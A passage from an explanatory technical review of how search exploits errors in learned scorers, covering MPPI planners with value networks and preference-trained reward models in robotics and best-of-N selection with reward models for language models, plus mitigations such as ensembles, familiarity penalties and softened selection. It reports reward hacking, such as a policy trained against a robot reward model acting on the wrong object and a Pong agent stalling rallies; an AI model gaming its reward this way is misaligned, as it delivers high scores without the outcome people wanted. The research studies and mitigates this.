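4. It averages the plans with these weights, executes the first action of the average and discards the rest.

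A lower temperature λ makes the planner search harder by giving more weight to high-scoring plans. A plan that scores one unit higher than another gets 1.4 times the other's weight at λ = 3, but e^100 times at λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, MPPI becomes best-of-N over plans. Because MPPI averages actions, whereas MCTS averages scores, a single overrated plan can take almost all the weight when λ is low.

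### One planner, two algorithms

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compares two learning algorithms with similar networks and loss functions. TD-MPC2 plans with MPPI. MR.Q also learns to predict the effects of actions, but only to help its networks represent the robot's state usefully, and its policy acts without search. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and also ran TD-MPC2 without the planner.

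The planner looks three steps ahead. It scores a plan by

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃)),

where the r terms are predicted rewards, γ is a discount of 0.99 and s₃ is the predicted state after three steps. Q(s, a) is the value network's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, and π(s₃) is the action the policy would choose in s₃. The planner refines 512 plans over six rounds and then picks one of the best at random, favouring higher scores.

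Adding the planner lowered MR.Q's performance on 16 of 17 tasks. TD-MPC2 did better with the planner on 12 of the 17. Those 12 were 11 of the 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite but only one of the five from Gym, another standard benchmark, so the planner doesn't reliably help TD-MPC2 either.

Prediction accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the predicted value of a plan was off by 4 points for MR.Q and 41 for TD-MPC2. Yet the planner lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

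Search can fail even when every prediction is perfect. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a robot has ten possible actions at each step, and only one of them keeps the goal reachable. A planner that tries 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of finding a good three-step plan, but only about one chance in ten million of finding a good ten-step plan. A better scorer would not help, because the planner is so unlikely to propose a good long plan. This is one reason planners of this type look only a few steps ahead.

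### How the value estimates become too high

The value network learns from recorded steps. Each record contains a state s, the action a that the robot took, the reward r and the next state s′. Training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)).

When the planner controls the robot, the search chooses the action a, while the policy still chooses π(s′). The network therefore trains on the search's actions, but its targets depend on estimates for the policy's actions, which the data may not contain.

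Suppose the planner turns left in state s′, while the policy would turn right. The network estimates the value of turning right at 12, but the true value is 8. Every step that leads to s′ then gets a target that is about 4 points too high, and training passes this error back to earlier states. If the policy controlled the robot, it would turn right, and the lower return would correct the estimate. With the planner in control, the robot may seldom turn right, so the error can persist. The policy also learns to choose actions with high estimates, so it tends to settle on actions whose values are overestimated.

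To measure the effect, Chang and colleagues sampled states and actions from fully trained robots and replayed each one 100 times in the simulator. With the planner, MR.Q's value network overestimated the return in nearly every environment. The overestimate was smallest in Ant, a four-legged walking task and the only one where the planner helped. TD-MPC2's estimates were less inflated overall but high on the five tasks where it did better without the planner. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) had already traced persistent overestimation in TD-MPC2 to the same mismatch between the planner and the policy.

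These value networks learned from the simulator's rewards, without any human judgment, so training on outcomes doesn't by itself stop search from exploiting a scorer's errors. However, AlphaZero's value network was trained on the results of finished games, while the training targets here combine the next few rewards with the network's own estimate of all later ones. TD-Gammon also learned from its own later estimates, but the same network chose its moves, so it tended to move into positions it overrated.

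The errors also aren't always in the same direction. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test of TD-MPC2's value network on the actions of a much stronger policy in a task where a simulated dog runs. When TD-MPC2 was trained without a planner, its estimates were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, probably because the planner had tried more good actions.

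### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

One remedy would be to run the planner for every training target, so that the targets use the planner's actions. With 256 examples per batch, each update would require 256 searches. *TD-M(PC)²* instead trains the policy to stay close to the planner's actions. Chang and colleagues argue that this gives the policy an unstable target, because the planner's choices change much faster during training than the policy's.

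The paper's solution, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and at the end of each plan. If the networks' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the lowest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54s too low. The estimates should be similar for actions that are common in the data and vary more for unfamiliar ones. If s is 1 point for a familiar action and 10 for an unfamiliar one, taking the minimum lowers the familiar action's estimate by about 1.5 points and the unfamiliar one's by about 15, which makes the search less likely to choose the unfamiliar action.

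The table gives average scores after a million steps of training. A Gym score of 1 matches the performance of TD3, an older algorithm, and the other scores are in thousands of points.

| Algorithm | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
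| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

MRS.Q recovered the lost performance on Gym and did much better than MR.Q on the humanoid tasks. On DeepMind Control, it still scored slightly below MR.Q without search. In a speed test, it took 53 hours to train, compared with 10 for MR.Q.

MRS.Q also changed some other settings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum, but separate tests do. With two value networks instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid tasks with hands, but only by 0.04 on DeepMind Control. Keeping the minimum in training but using the average of the ten estimates during planning lowered the score on Gym by 0.33, so the minimum matters in planning as well as in training. Adding the minimum to TD-MPC2 raised its average score on all four benchmarks, though the gain on Gym was within the margin of error.

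### Planning on learned preferences

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used MPPI to search against reward models trained on comparisons. One of their tasks was to open a drawer with a robot arm. They first trained a *cloned policy* to imitate ten scripted demonstrations. At each step, the planner took this policy's plan for the next 20 actions and made 256 copies with random noise added. It predicted their outcomes with the simulator itself, so an inaccurate model of the robot could not have caused the failures.

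The scorer was a small network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of 50-step clips. It rated each step, and the planner added up the ratings. The synthetic labels came from a formula that favoured the clip with the higher true return, and they matched the true order in 86% to 88% of pairs. For the human labels, one of the authors compared 300 pairs of clips in random order and could answer "can't tell".

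| Method on the drawer task | True return | Runs in which the drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Equal weights for all 256 plans | 852 | 10 of 10 |
| True reward, hard search | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 synthetic labels, gentle search | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| 500 synthetic labels, hard search | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| 300 human labels, gentle search | 851 | 20 of 20 |
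| 300 human labels, hard search | 216 | 0 of 20 |

Gentle search means λ = 3 and hard search means λ = 0.01. Hard search improved on the cloned policy when it used the true reward, but lost 76% of the cloned policy's return when it used a reward learned from human labels, so the search itself wasn't the problem. In recorded episodes with the human labels, the arm made the pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle, without touching it. With synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data didn't cover and stayed there.

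More labels helped on this task but not on every task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search scored 948 on the drawer, better than the cloned policy. On plate-slide, where the arm pushes a plate to a target, hard search scored only 319 with the same number of labels, compared with 1,111 for the cloned policy.

The same pattern appeared with 2,000 labels from crowd workers on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Gentle search raised the score from the cloned policy's 412 to 480, but hard search lowered it to 262. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, hard search also did worse than gentle search when it used the true reward. The robot usually fell before the end of the episode, and a 20-step plan can't account for a fall more than 20 steps ahead.

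Bakshi and Bose also tried a less idealized setup, replacing the planner's simulator with a learned model of the robot. Hard search on the drawer task then scored 650 with the learned scorer and 1,013 with the true reward. A scorer that worked from camera images ranked unseen pairs about as well as the original, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

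The scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels put 88% of unseen labelled pairs in the right order, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The labelled clips came from different episodes with different amounts of noise, so their returns varied a lot. The 256 proposals are small variations on one plan from one state, which makes them much harder to tell apart.

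The opposite happened on Hopper, where the scorer's ratings of single steps had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data, but the correlation for the planner's proposals was 0.66. Tests on labelled data therefore overestimated the scorer's accuracy on the planner's proposals in some cases and underestimated it in others.

A weak correlation hurts because search has to make up for the noise in the plan it executes. Averaging 256 noisy plans with equal weights cancels most of the noise and gives something close to the cloned policy's plan, whereas a hard search executes nearly a single plan, noise included. In these tasks, the noise lowered a plan's true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations in most cases, and the learned scorers recovered only part of this loss by choosing better plans.

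This also explains why search helped on window-open, where the arm slides a window. The loss from noise was only 0.33 standard deviations there, and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0. Hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. Most states in this task were unlike the labelled data even without search, so going outside the training data doesn't always lead to failure.

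The correlation of 0.07 was for states on the cloned policy's path. On the drawer task, the scorer ranked proposals even less accurately in the states that hard search reached. Over a whole episode, its choices among the proposals lowered the true return by 151 compared with choosing at random. With the human labels, the choices lowered it by 373, and with the true reward, they raised it by 632.

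### How much a search can lose

Bakshi and Bose prove a bound on the harm that a scorer's errors can do in a single planning step. Let w_i be plan i's weight divided by its equal share, so that w_i = 1 for every plan means no search. They measure how far the planner has moved from equal weights by

s = √(average of (w_i − 1)²).

Picking a single plan out of N gives s = √(N − 1), which is about 16 for N = 256. Splitting the weight equally among the k best plans gives s = √(N/k − 1).

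Let e_i be the amount by which the scorer overrates plan i, and let σ be the standard deviation of these errors across the proposals. The predicted gain is the weighted average score minus the plain average, and the true gain is the same difference in true returns. Subtracting one from the other leaves

predicted gain − true gain = average of (w_i − 1)(e_i − ē),

where ē is the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot be larger than the product of the two factors' typical sizes, so

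|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ · s.

The true gain therefore differs from the predicted gain by at most the error spread times the distance moved. An error that all the proposals share cancels out, as shared errors did in TD-Gammon's choice of moves.

For example, suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and σ is 0.5. If the top plan scores 3 above the average, picking it has a predicted gain of 3, but the error could be as large as 8, so the true result could be a loss of 5. Spreading the weight over the best 64 plans has a predicted gain of about 1.27 and a maximum error of 0.87, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.40. The worst case occurs only if the errors overrate exactly the plans the search selects. The winner's curse is usually much milder, but a planner makes hundreds of choices per episode, and some of the errors may be very bad.

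The predicted gain is at most s times the standard deviation of the scores. By the bound, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain if σ is at least as large as that standard deviation. In that case, the safest choice is to skip the search and weight all the plans equally.

The guarantee covers only the choice among proposals. It doesn't cover losses after a 20-step plan ends, and it measures gains against an average noisy proposal, which is usually worse than the cloned policy's own plan.

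### Pairs that people could not tell apart

The human labels matched the true order in 97.6% of the pairs where the person chose a clip. The scorer trained on the human labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 0.97, but gave the worst results on the drawer task.

The difference came from the 55 pairs, out of 300, whose clips the person couldn't tell apart. Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on the same clips with different labels. When they labeled all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did as well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they instead dropped the 55 undecided pairs and labeled the rest in their true order, hard search never opened the drawer. The undecided pairs therefore contained information that the scorer couldn't get from the easier ones, which makes sense because the planner also has to choose between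 very similar plans.

A held-out test can't detect this problem because an undecided pair has no recorded order to check. Pairwise training data doesn't have to include undecided pairs, since a simulator can order every pair, but human comparisons are likely to include some. The effect also depends on the task. On plate-slide, hard search scored higher with human labels (1,066) than with synthetic labels on the same pairs (499).

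### Repairs

Labelling the planner's own behaviour worked best. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, ran the planner with it, and used the remaining 250 of their 500 labels on pairs from the resulting episodes. This raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. It is the same fix as retraining a Go program on positions its search visits, except that each new label here would normally require a person's judgment.

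They also tried a *cautious ensemble*, which scores a plan by averaging the scores from five reward models and subtracting their standard deviation. The table compares it with standard hard search and with a planner that sets its temperature automatically.

| Planner | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hard search | 504 | 216 | 436 |
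| Cautious ensemble | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated temperature | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Cloned policy, no planner | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

The ensemble helps when its members disagree about the plans that search favours. It helped on the drawer task with synthetic labels, and combining it with the new labels from the planner's episodes raised the return to 975. But networks trained on the same comparisons share many mistakes. Across all the tasks, the disagreement between the five models understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. With human labels, the planner using the ensemble opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

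The calibrated temperature uses the bound. Someone first ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and c is the share of these pairs that the scorer puts in the same order. If the scores and true returns are normally distributed, their correlation is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)),

and the error spread is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. A scorer that orders half the pairs correctly has ρ = 0, so the planner doesn't search. If it orders three quarters correctly, ρ is 0.71, and so is the ratio of the error spread to the standard deviation of the scores. The planner then moves away from equal weights only until a further step would add more to the possible error than to the predicted gain. It does this with weights that rise in a straight line above a cutoff, instead of exponentially.

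This was the safest of the methods, and it succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-slide tasks. It was safe largely because it searched so little, and with the human-label scorer it didn't search at all. It never beat the cloned policy on these tasks.

The rankings in these tests came from the true returns, which a real robot wouldn't have. If a person ranks the pairs instead, the calibration test can't reveal mistakes that the scorer learned from that same person's labels. When the author who labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it succeeded in all 10.

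### Targets compared on the same data

The experiments with value networks and those with reward models don't show which training target is safer for search, because they differ in much more than the target. Chang and colleagues trained their value networks on up to a million steps, kept updating them with data from the planner, and used them with a learned model of the robot. Bakshi and Bose trained each scorer once, usually on a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, and planned with the true simulator.

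An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the target. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models on comparisons between clips of one or two seconds, then trained policies to maximize the learned reward. In one test, they replaced the comparisons with each clip's true total reward and fitted the model by squared error. Both kinds of label came from the same simulator, so neither contained human error.

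On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than total rewards, even though a comparison contains less information. Christiano and colleagues suggest that rewards of very different sizes made regression on the totals difficult. If one clip is worth 1,000 points, a 5% error on it adds 2,500 to the squared error, while predicting 8 for a clip worth 2 adds 36. Training therefore concentrates on the largest rewards. On Atari games, where Christiano and colleagues kept little more than each reward's sign, neither comparisons nor total rewards worked consistently better. These experiments trained a policy instead of searching at each step, but they don't support the idea that pairwise training is worse for control.

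The timing of the labels also mattered. Reward models trained only on comparisons from the start of training did poorly. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally could go on indefinitely.

Newer reward models for robots combine the two kinds of target. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to predict progress through successful demonstrations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to choose the better of two attempts. Failed attempts have no obvious progress value at each moment, but they can still be used in comparisons.

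Comparing whole attempts doesn't show when something went wrong. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares moments within one attempt, such as just before and just after a robot drops a cup. In a test with the same starting model and training budget, adding these comparisons to progress labels improved policies more than adding comparisons between whole attempts did. The combination of progress labels and within-attempt comparisons also worked better than either alone.

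Such models still have errors that training can exploit. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training a policy against Robometer raised its success rate at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but also taught it to act on the wrong object. Training can reinforce such failures even when the model scores them below successes, because they only need to score higher than the attempts they replace.

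### Best-of-N with robot policies

Best-of-N can be applied to single actions as well as to plans. Bakshi and Bose made N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action and executed the one with the highest score. On the drawer task, a single noisy action gave a return of 755, but best-of-16 gave 530 when the scorer was trained on 500 synthetic pairs. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-N beat the single noisy action for every N they tried.

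Search can also go wrong without a learned scorer. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, sampled actions from a policy that works from camera images and written instructions. They predicted each action's outcome in a simulator and rated it with a hand-written formula that scored progress and safety. They then added errors to the simulator, such as noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, or an arm that responded too strongly to commands.

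Across 60 test cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators, compared with 49.8% for an accurate one. Search helped on average but made results worse on some tasks. With noisy object positions, the robot handed over a soda can in five of ten attempts at N = 5 and in one of ten at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked such examples after seeing the results, and ten attempts per setting is a small sample. A larger set of runs confirmed the decline for one group of tasks near simulated human hands, where safe completion fell from 77% at N = 30 to 64% at N = 75.

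Rejecting every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe would not solve the problem, because with a larger N the search also finds more unsafe actions that look safe to the simulator. Choosing randomly among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped modestly. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, this raised the safe completion rate at N = 75 from 48.7% to 53.0%.

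In another experiment, a preference-trained reward model did better than a value network at selecting actions. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, trained the reward model on 20 million computer-generated comparisons, in which the better action was the one closer to an expert's. Their Bradley–Terry loss had an extra term for how much closer the better action was. Choosing among sampled actions with this model raised a robot policy's average success rate by 9 percentage points in simulation, to 47.5%, and by 25 points on unfamiliar tasks with a real robot. In simulation, the same policy did worse with V-GPS, an existing method that selects actions with a value network, than it did alone.

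## Language models: choosing the best of many answers by a preference-trained score

When a language model answers an open-ended question, the true objective is usually what people think of the answer. Measuring that for every N would take a huge number of human comparisons, so much of the evidence about best-of-N comes from experiments that use a second model in place of human judges.

### A reward model in place of people

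Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) ran the best-known of these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or *gold*, scores. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by gold score, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-N to choose answers by a smaller model's score, and rated the chosen answers with the gold model.

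To put different values of N on one scale, Gao and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the search's answers depart from the policy's usual ones. For each answer, take the log of how much more likely best-of-N is to return it than a single draw is to produce it. The KL divergence is the average of these logs over the answers that best-of-N returns. For an answer at quantile u, the ratio is N·u^(N−1), so

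KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence depends only on N, not on the question or the reward model. For N = 100, it is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62. The paper defines distance as the square root, d = √KL, which is 1.90 in this case.

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score of the chosen answers, compared with that of a random answer, closely follows the curve

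R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets the early gain from search, and β sets how quickly errors cancel it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| N | 1 | 16 | 148 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 0 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gain in gold score | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, sampling 400 times as many answers as the best N loses a third of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

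Larger reward models led to higher gold scores and a later, weaker decline. More training data also helped, although models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the search because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also about the same for both policies, so the larger one didn't exploit the reward model more.

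The gold standard in this experiment is itself a preference-trained model. If it makes the same mistake as the smaller models, such as scoring confident nonsense highly, answers that exploit the mistake count as good. Gao and colleagues therefore regard their measurements as a lower bound on overoptimization. The labels also always matched the gold scores, whereas human labelers contradict each other and themselves.

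The choice of gold model also affects the result. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, each with a different share of its training labels reversed, and used each in turn as the gold standard. The gold score showed almost no decline under best-of-N when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels. With a gold model trained on 15% reversed labels, the score eventually fell for nearly every reward model used in the search. In both cases, the reward models used in the search agreed with the gold model on roughly 70% to 80% of pairs.

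### How well score differences predict preferences

A reward model can predict ordinary preferences well and still mislead a search. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) checked whether the difference between two answers' scores predicted how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the scores predicted.

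These results apply to answers like those in the training data. When both answers in a pair had high scores, the models picked the preferred one less often. The paper suggests that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that their scores lie closer together. Best-of-N with a large N depends on comparisons between high-scoring answers.

The models made a few very large errors. In one test pair, they scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections far above an admission of not knowing. The researchers had written both answers, but the models had trained only on machine-written ones.

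Anthropic's researchers also split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a chatbot to maximize the first model's score. The two models scored the chatbot about equally at first, but later in training the second gave it lower scores than the first did. Both halves came from the same pool of annotators, so this gap doesn't include errors that the two models shared.

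More recent tests also find fairly good calibration on ordinary pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies when predictions are grouped by size. On RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs, the error was below 0.1, or ten percentage points. The researchers had chosen their training settings partly for low calibration error on other data, so a typical reward model may do worse.

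Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined choices among four answers. They converted the scores into probabilities of being the best answer with the formula

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j),

which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give the top answer a 53% chance. Better-calibrated reward models were usually more accurate, but not always. The link was weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions, possibly because a small slip there makes the whole answer wrong.

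A reward model can be well calibrated across a mixed set of answers but still misjudge answers from particular sources. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those expected from chatbots' public ratings, and found that the reward model overvalued some chatbots' answers. A correction based on two chatbots brought the implied win rates closer to the expected ones, even for other chatbots.

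*InfAlign* (2024) calls reward models "typically miscalibrated", meaning that an answer's score doesn't match its rank among answers to the same prompt. The paper scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that scores usually didn't match ranks, with a mismatch that varied between prompts. Bradley–Terry training gives no reason to expect a match, and best-of-N works without one. The result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that score differences predict preferences well, because that finding concerns a different kind of calibration.

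Even the calibration of a reward model's preferences is a poor guide to how well the model works in best-of-N. For each pair of reward models, Wen and colleagues treated one as the gold standard, used the other to choose answers by best-of-N, and measured how much of the possible gain in gold score this achieved. The rank correlation of this measure with calibration error was only 0.17, compared with 0.66 for accuracy. Tripling every score would ruin a model's calibration without changing which answers best-of-N returns.

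### How the size of rare errors decides the outcome

Independent, normally distributed errors never make a larger search yield worse answers, as in the winner's-curse calculations, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must make their curves fall. Gui and colleagues worked out which kinds of error do cause a decline.

Suppose half of all answers are correct. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the score is this value plus a random error. An answer with score s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The highest score tends to rise as the number of sampled answers, N, grows, so the chance that the chosen answer is correct depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1 when s is large.

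With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the smaller error is e^(s − 1/2) times as likely. This ratio grows without limit as s increases, so a very high score almost guarantees a correct answer. Laplace errors have a density proportional to e^(−|x|), which gives a ratio of e at every high score. If the density falls only as 1/x³, an example of a *heavy tail*, the ratio is (s/(s − 1))³, which approaches 1. An extremely high score is then almost no evidence that the answer is correct, because a huge error is about as likely on a wrong answer as on a correct one.

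| Type of error | Chance of being correct at score 3 | At score 10 | At score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (1/x³) | 77% | 58% | 51% |

As N grows, best-of-N therefore keeps improving if the errors are Gaussian, levels off if they are Laplace, and falls back to the quality of a random answer if they are heavy-tailed. Independent heavy-tailed errors can remove the whole benefit of search, but they don't make the chosen answers worse than random.

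Search can do worse than picking an answer at random if the errors are larger on bad answers, even when they are Gaussian. If the standard deviation stays at 1 for correct answers but rises to 2 for wrong ones, 67% of answers with a score of 2 are correct, but only 14% of those with a score of 4 are. This is because a wrong answer needs an error of two standard deviations to reach 4, while a correct one needs three. About one answer in 80 scores above 4, so a search with N = 100 often returns an answer in that range. Errors like this are plausible in a reward model trained on many good answers but few of the strange kinds of bad ones. Squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help, since best-of-N uses only their order.

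Quality may begin to decline only at an N larger than anyone uses. Gui and colleagues simulated searches with up to 512 candidates and errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when its parameter ν is smaller. With ν between 2.5 and 6, quality began to decline before N reached 512 at every level of correlation between score and true quality, though a higher correlation delayed and weakened the decline. With ν = 30, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory shows that it must eventually fall back to the average.

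In further simulations, errors grew as quality fell, and quality declined in four of six settings. In one of those four, the scorer still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

### Declines in real answer pools

Gui and colleagues tested real reward models and found that choosing high-scoring answers rarely lowered accuracy. They used a public collection with 32 answers per question from four language models, covering mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, precise instructions and Python programming. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming.

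In four of these six, best-of-N clearly became less accurate with more candidates. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2, then fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With the other three, best-of-N was less accurate than a single random answer for every N above 1, and by 7.6 to 17.1 points at N = 32. The worst results came from two models with about 7 billion parameters, but accuracy also fell with a 340-billion-parameter model, so size alone didn't prevent the problem.

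Larger searches on mathematics gave similar results. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each question in two sets of problems and scored them with four reward models. With both the question and the answer as input, none of the eight pairs of problem set and reward model showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy. With only the answer as input, one pair did. Its accuracy peaked when the reward model chose among 4 answers and was 6.0 points lower with 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format removed the clear decline, so the unfamiliar format may have caused it.

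These results show that overoptimization is not universal at values of N that developers are likely to use, but it also occurs outside programming. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found declines in mathematics and general reasoning when they used a small open reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The weaker reward model and the larger N could both help explain why Yu and colleagues saw declines where Gui and colleagues mostly did not.

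Gui and colleagues tested how well different measurements predicted when limiting N would help. Pairwise accuracy did better than the theory might suggest. It ranked a case where a limit helped above one where it didn't 97% of the time, compared with 98% for their measure of quality among the top-scoring answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The spread of the top scores, which requires no correctness labels, was a poor predictor. Pairwise accuracy can miss a flaw confined to a tiny share of answers, but the reward models that failed in this study were often bad at ranking in general.

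### Avoiding unfamiliar answers

If a reward model's worst errors are on answers unlike its training data, lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers should help. Yu and colleagues call this *caution*. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the language model. The small network should do this badly on unusual answers, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The search then picks the answer with the highest value of

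reward score − λ · (prediction error),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra computation is comparable to scoring each answer once more. Training the small network requires questions but no human labels.

The table shows accuracy at N = 512. The small network was trained only on GSM8K questions, so the other two columns show its accuracy on material it wasn't trained on.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
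|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward score with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but on two of them, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked even better. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from favoring typical answers, which helps when a language model's most common line of reasoning is usually right. Favoring typical answers could also mean rejecting a correct but unusual solution, and it can't correct a bias that affects typical answers.

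The choice of network to imitate also mattered. Yu and colleagues tried a common method for detecting novelty, which is to imitate the activations of a random network, in place of imitating the reward model's. GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 then reached at most 74.9%.

Ensemble methods score each answer with several reward models and use disagreement between the models as the sign that an answer is unfamiliar. They usually lower the answer's score in the same way as the robot planner's cautious ensemble. Suppose answer A averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and answer B averages 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 2.0 for A and 2.4 for B, so the search picks B. As before, the models' scores first need a common zero point.

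*RewardUQ* found that no uncertainty method, including ensembles, was consistently best. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. The tests used fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show how reliable the uncertainty estimates are for answers that a search has selected. Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

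### Softening the selection

Another approach keeps the scores unchanged but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring answer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose drawing N answers and choosing at random among the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the search picks one of the top 100. If M stays fixed, the developer can increase N without limiting the choice to ever more extreme scores.

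In the earlier example, the top-scoring 1% of answers are defective, and accuracy otherwise rises steadily with the score. Best-of-10 is correct 81% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost never. Choosing at random from the top tenth of a large sample returns a correct answer 85% of the time and a defective one 10% of the time, however large the sample. But this method gains less from search when the reward model is good. Without the defect, it would be correct 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000.

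Gui and colleagues tested a related method, *soft best-of-N*, which favours higher-ranked answers without always choosing the first. It raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the 65 combinations, although the margin of error just included zero. In the six combinations with bad top-scoring answers, the gain was 9.2 points. They also used labelled answers to choose a limit on N, then tested it on separate questions. This raised accuracy by 0.9 points overall and also by 9.2 in those six. Almost all the benefit came from the few combinations where ordinary best-of-N failed. Nearly all the cases where a limit clearly helped were in programming, but one was in graduate-level science.

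### New preference labels

New labels on the answers that search finds can correct a reward model's errors, which penalties and softer selection only work around. Anthropic's researchers recommended regular retraining because a preference model otherwise has little data on the better answers that an improved chatbot writes.

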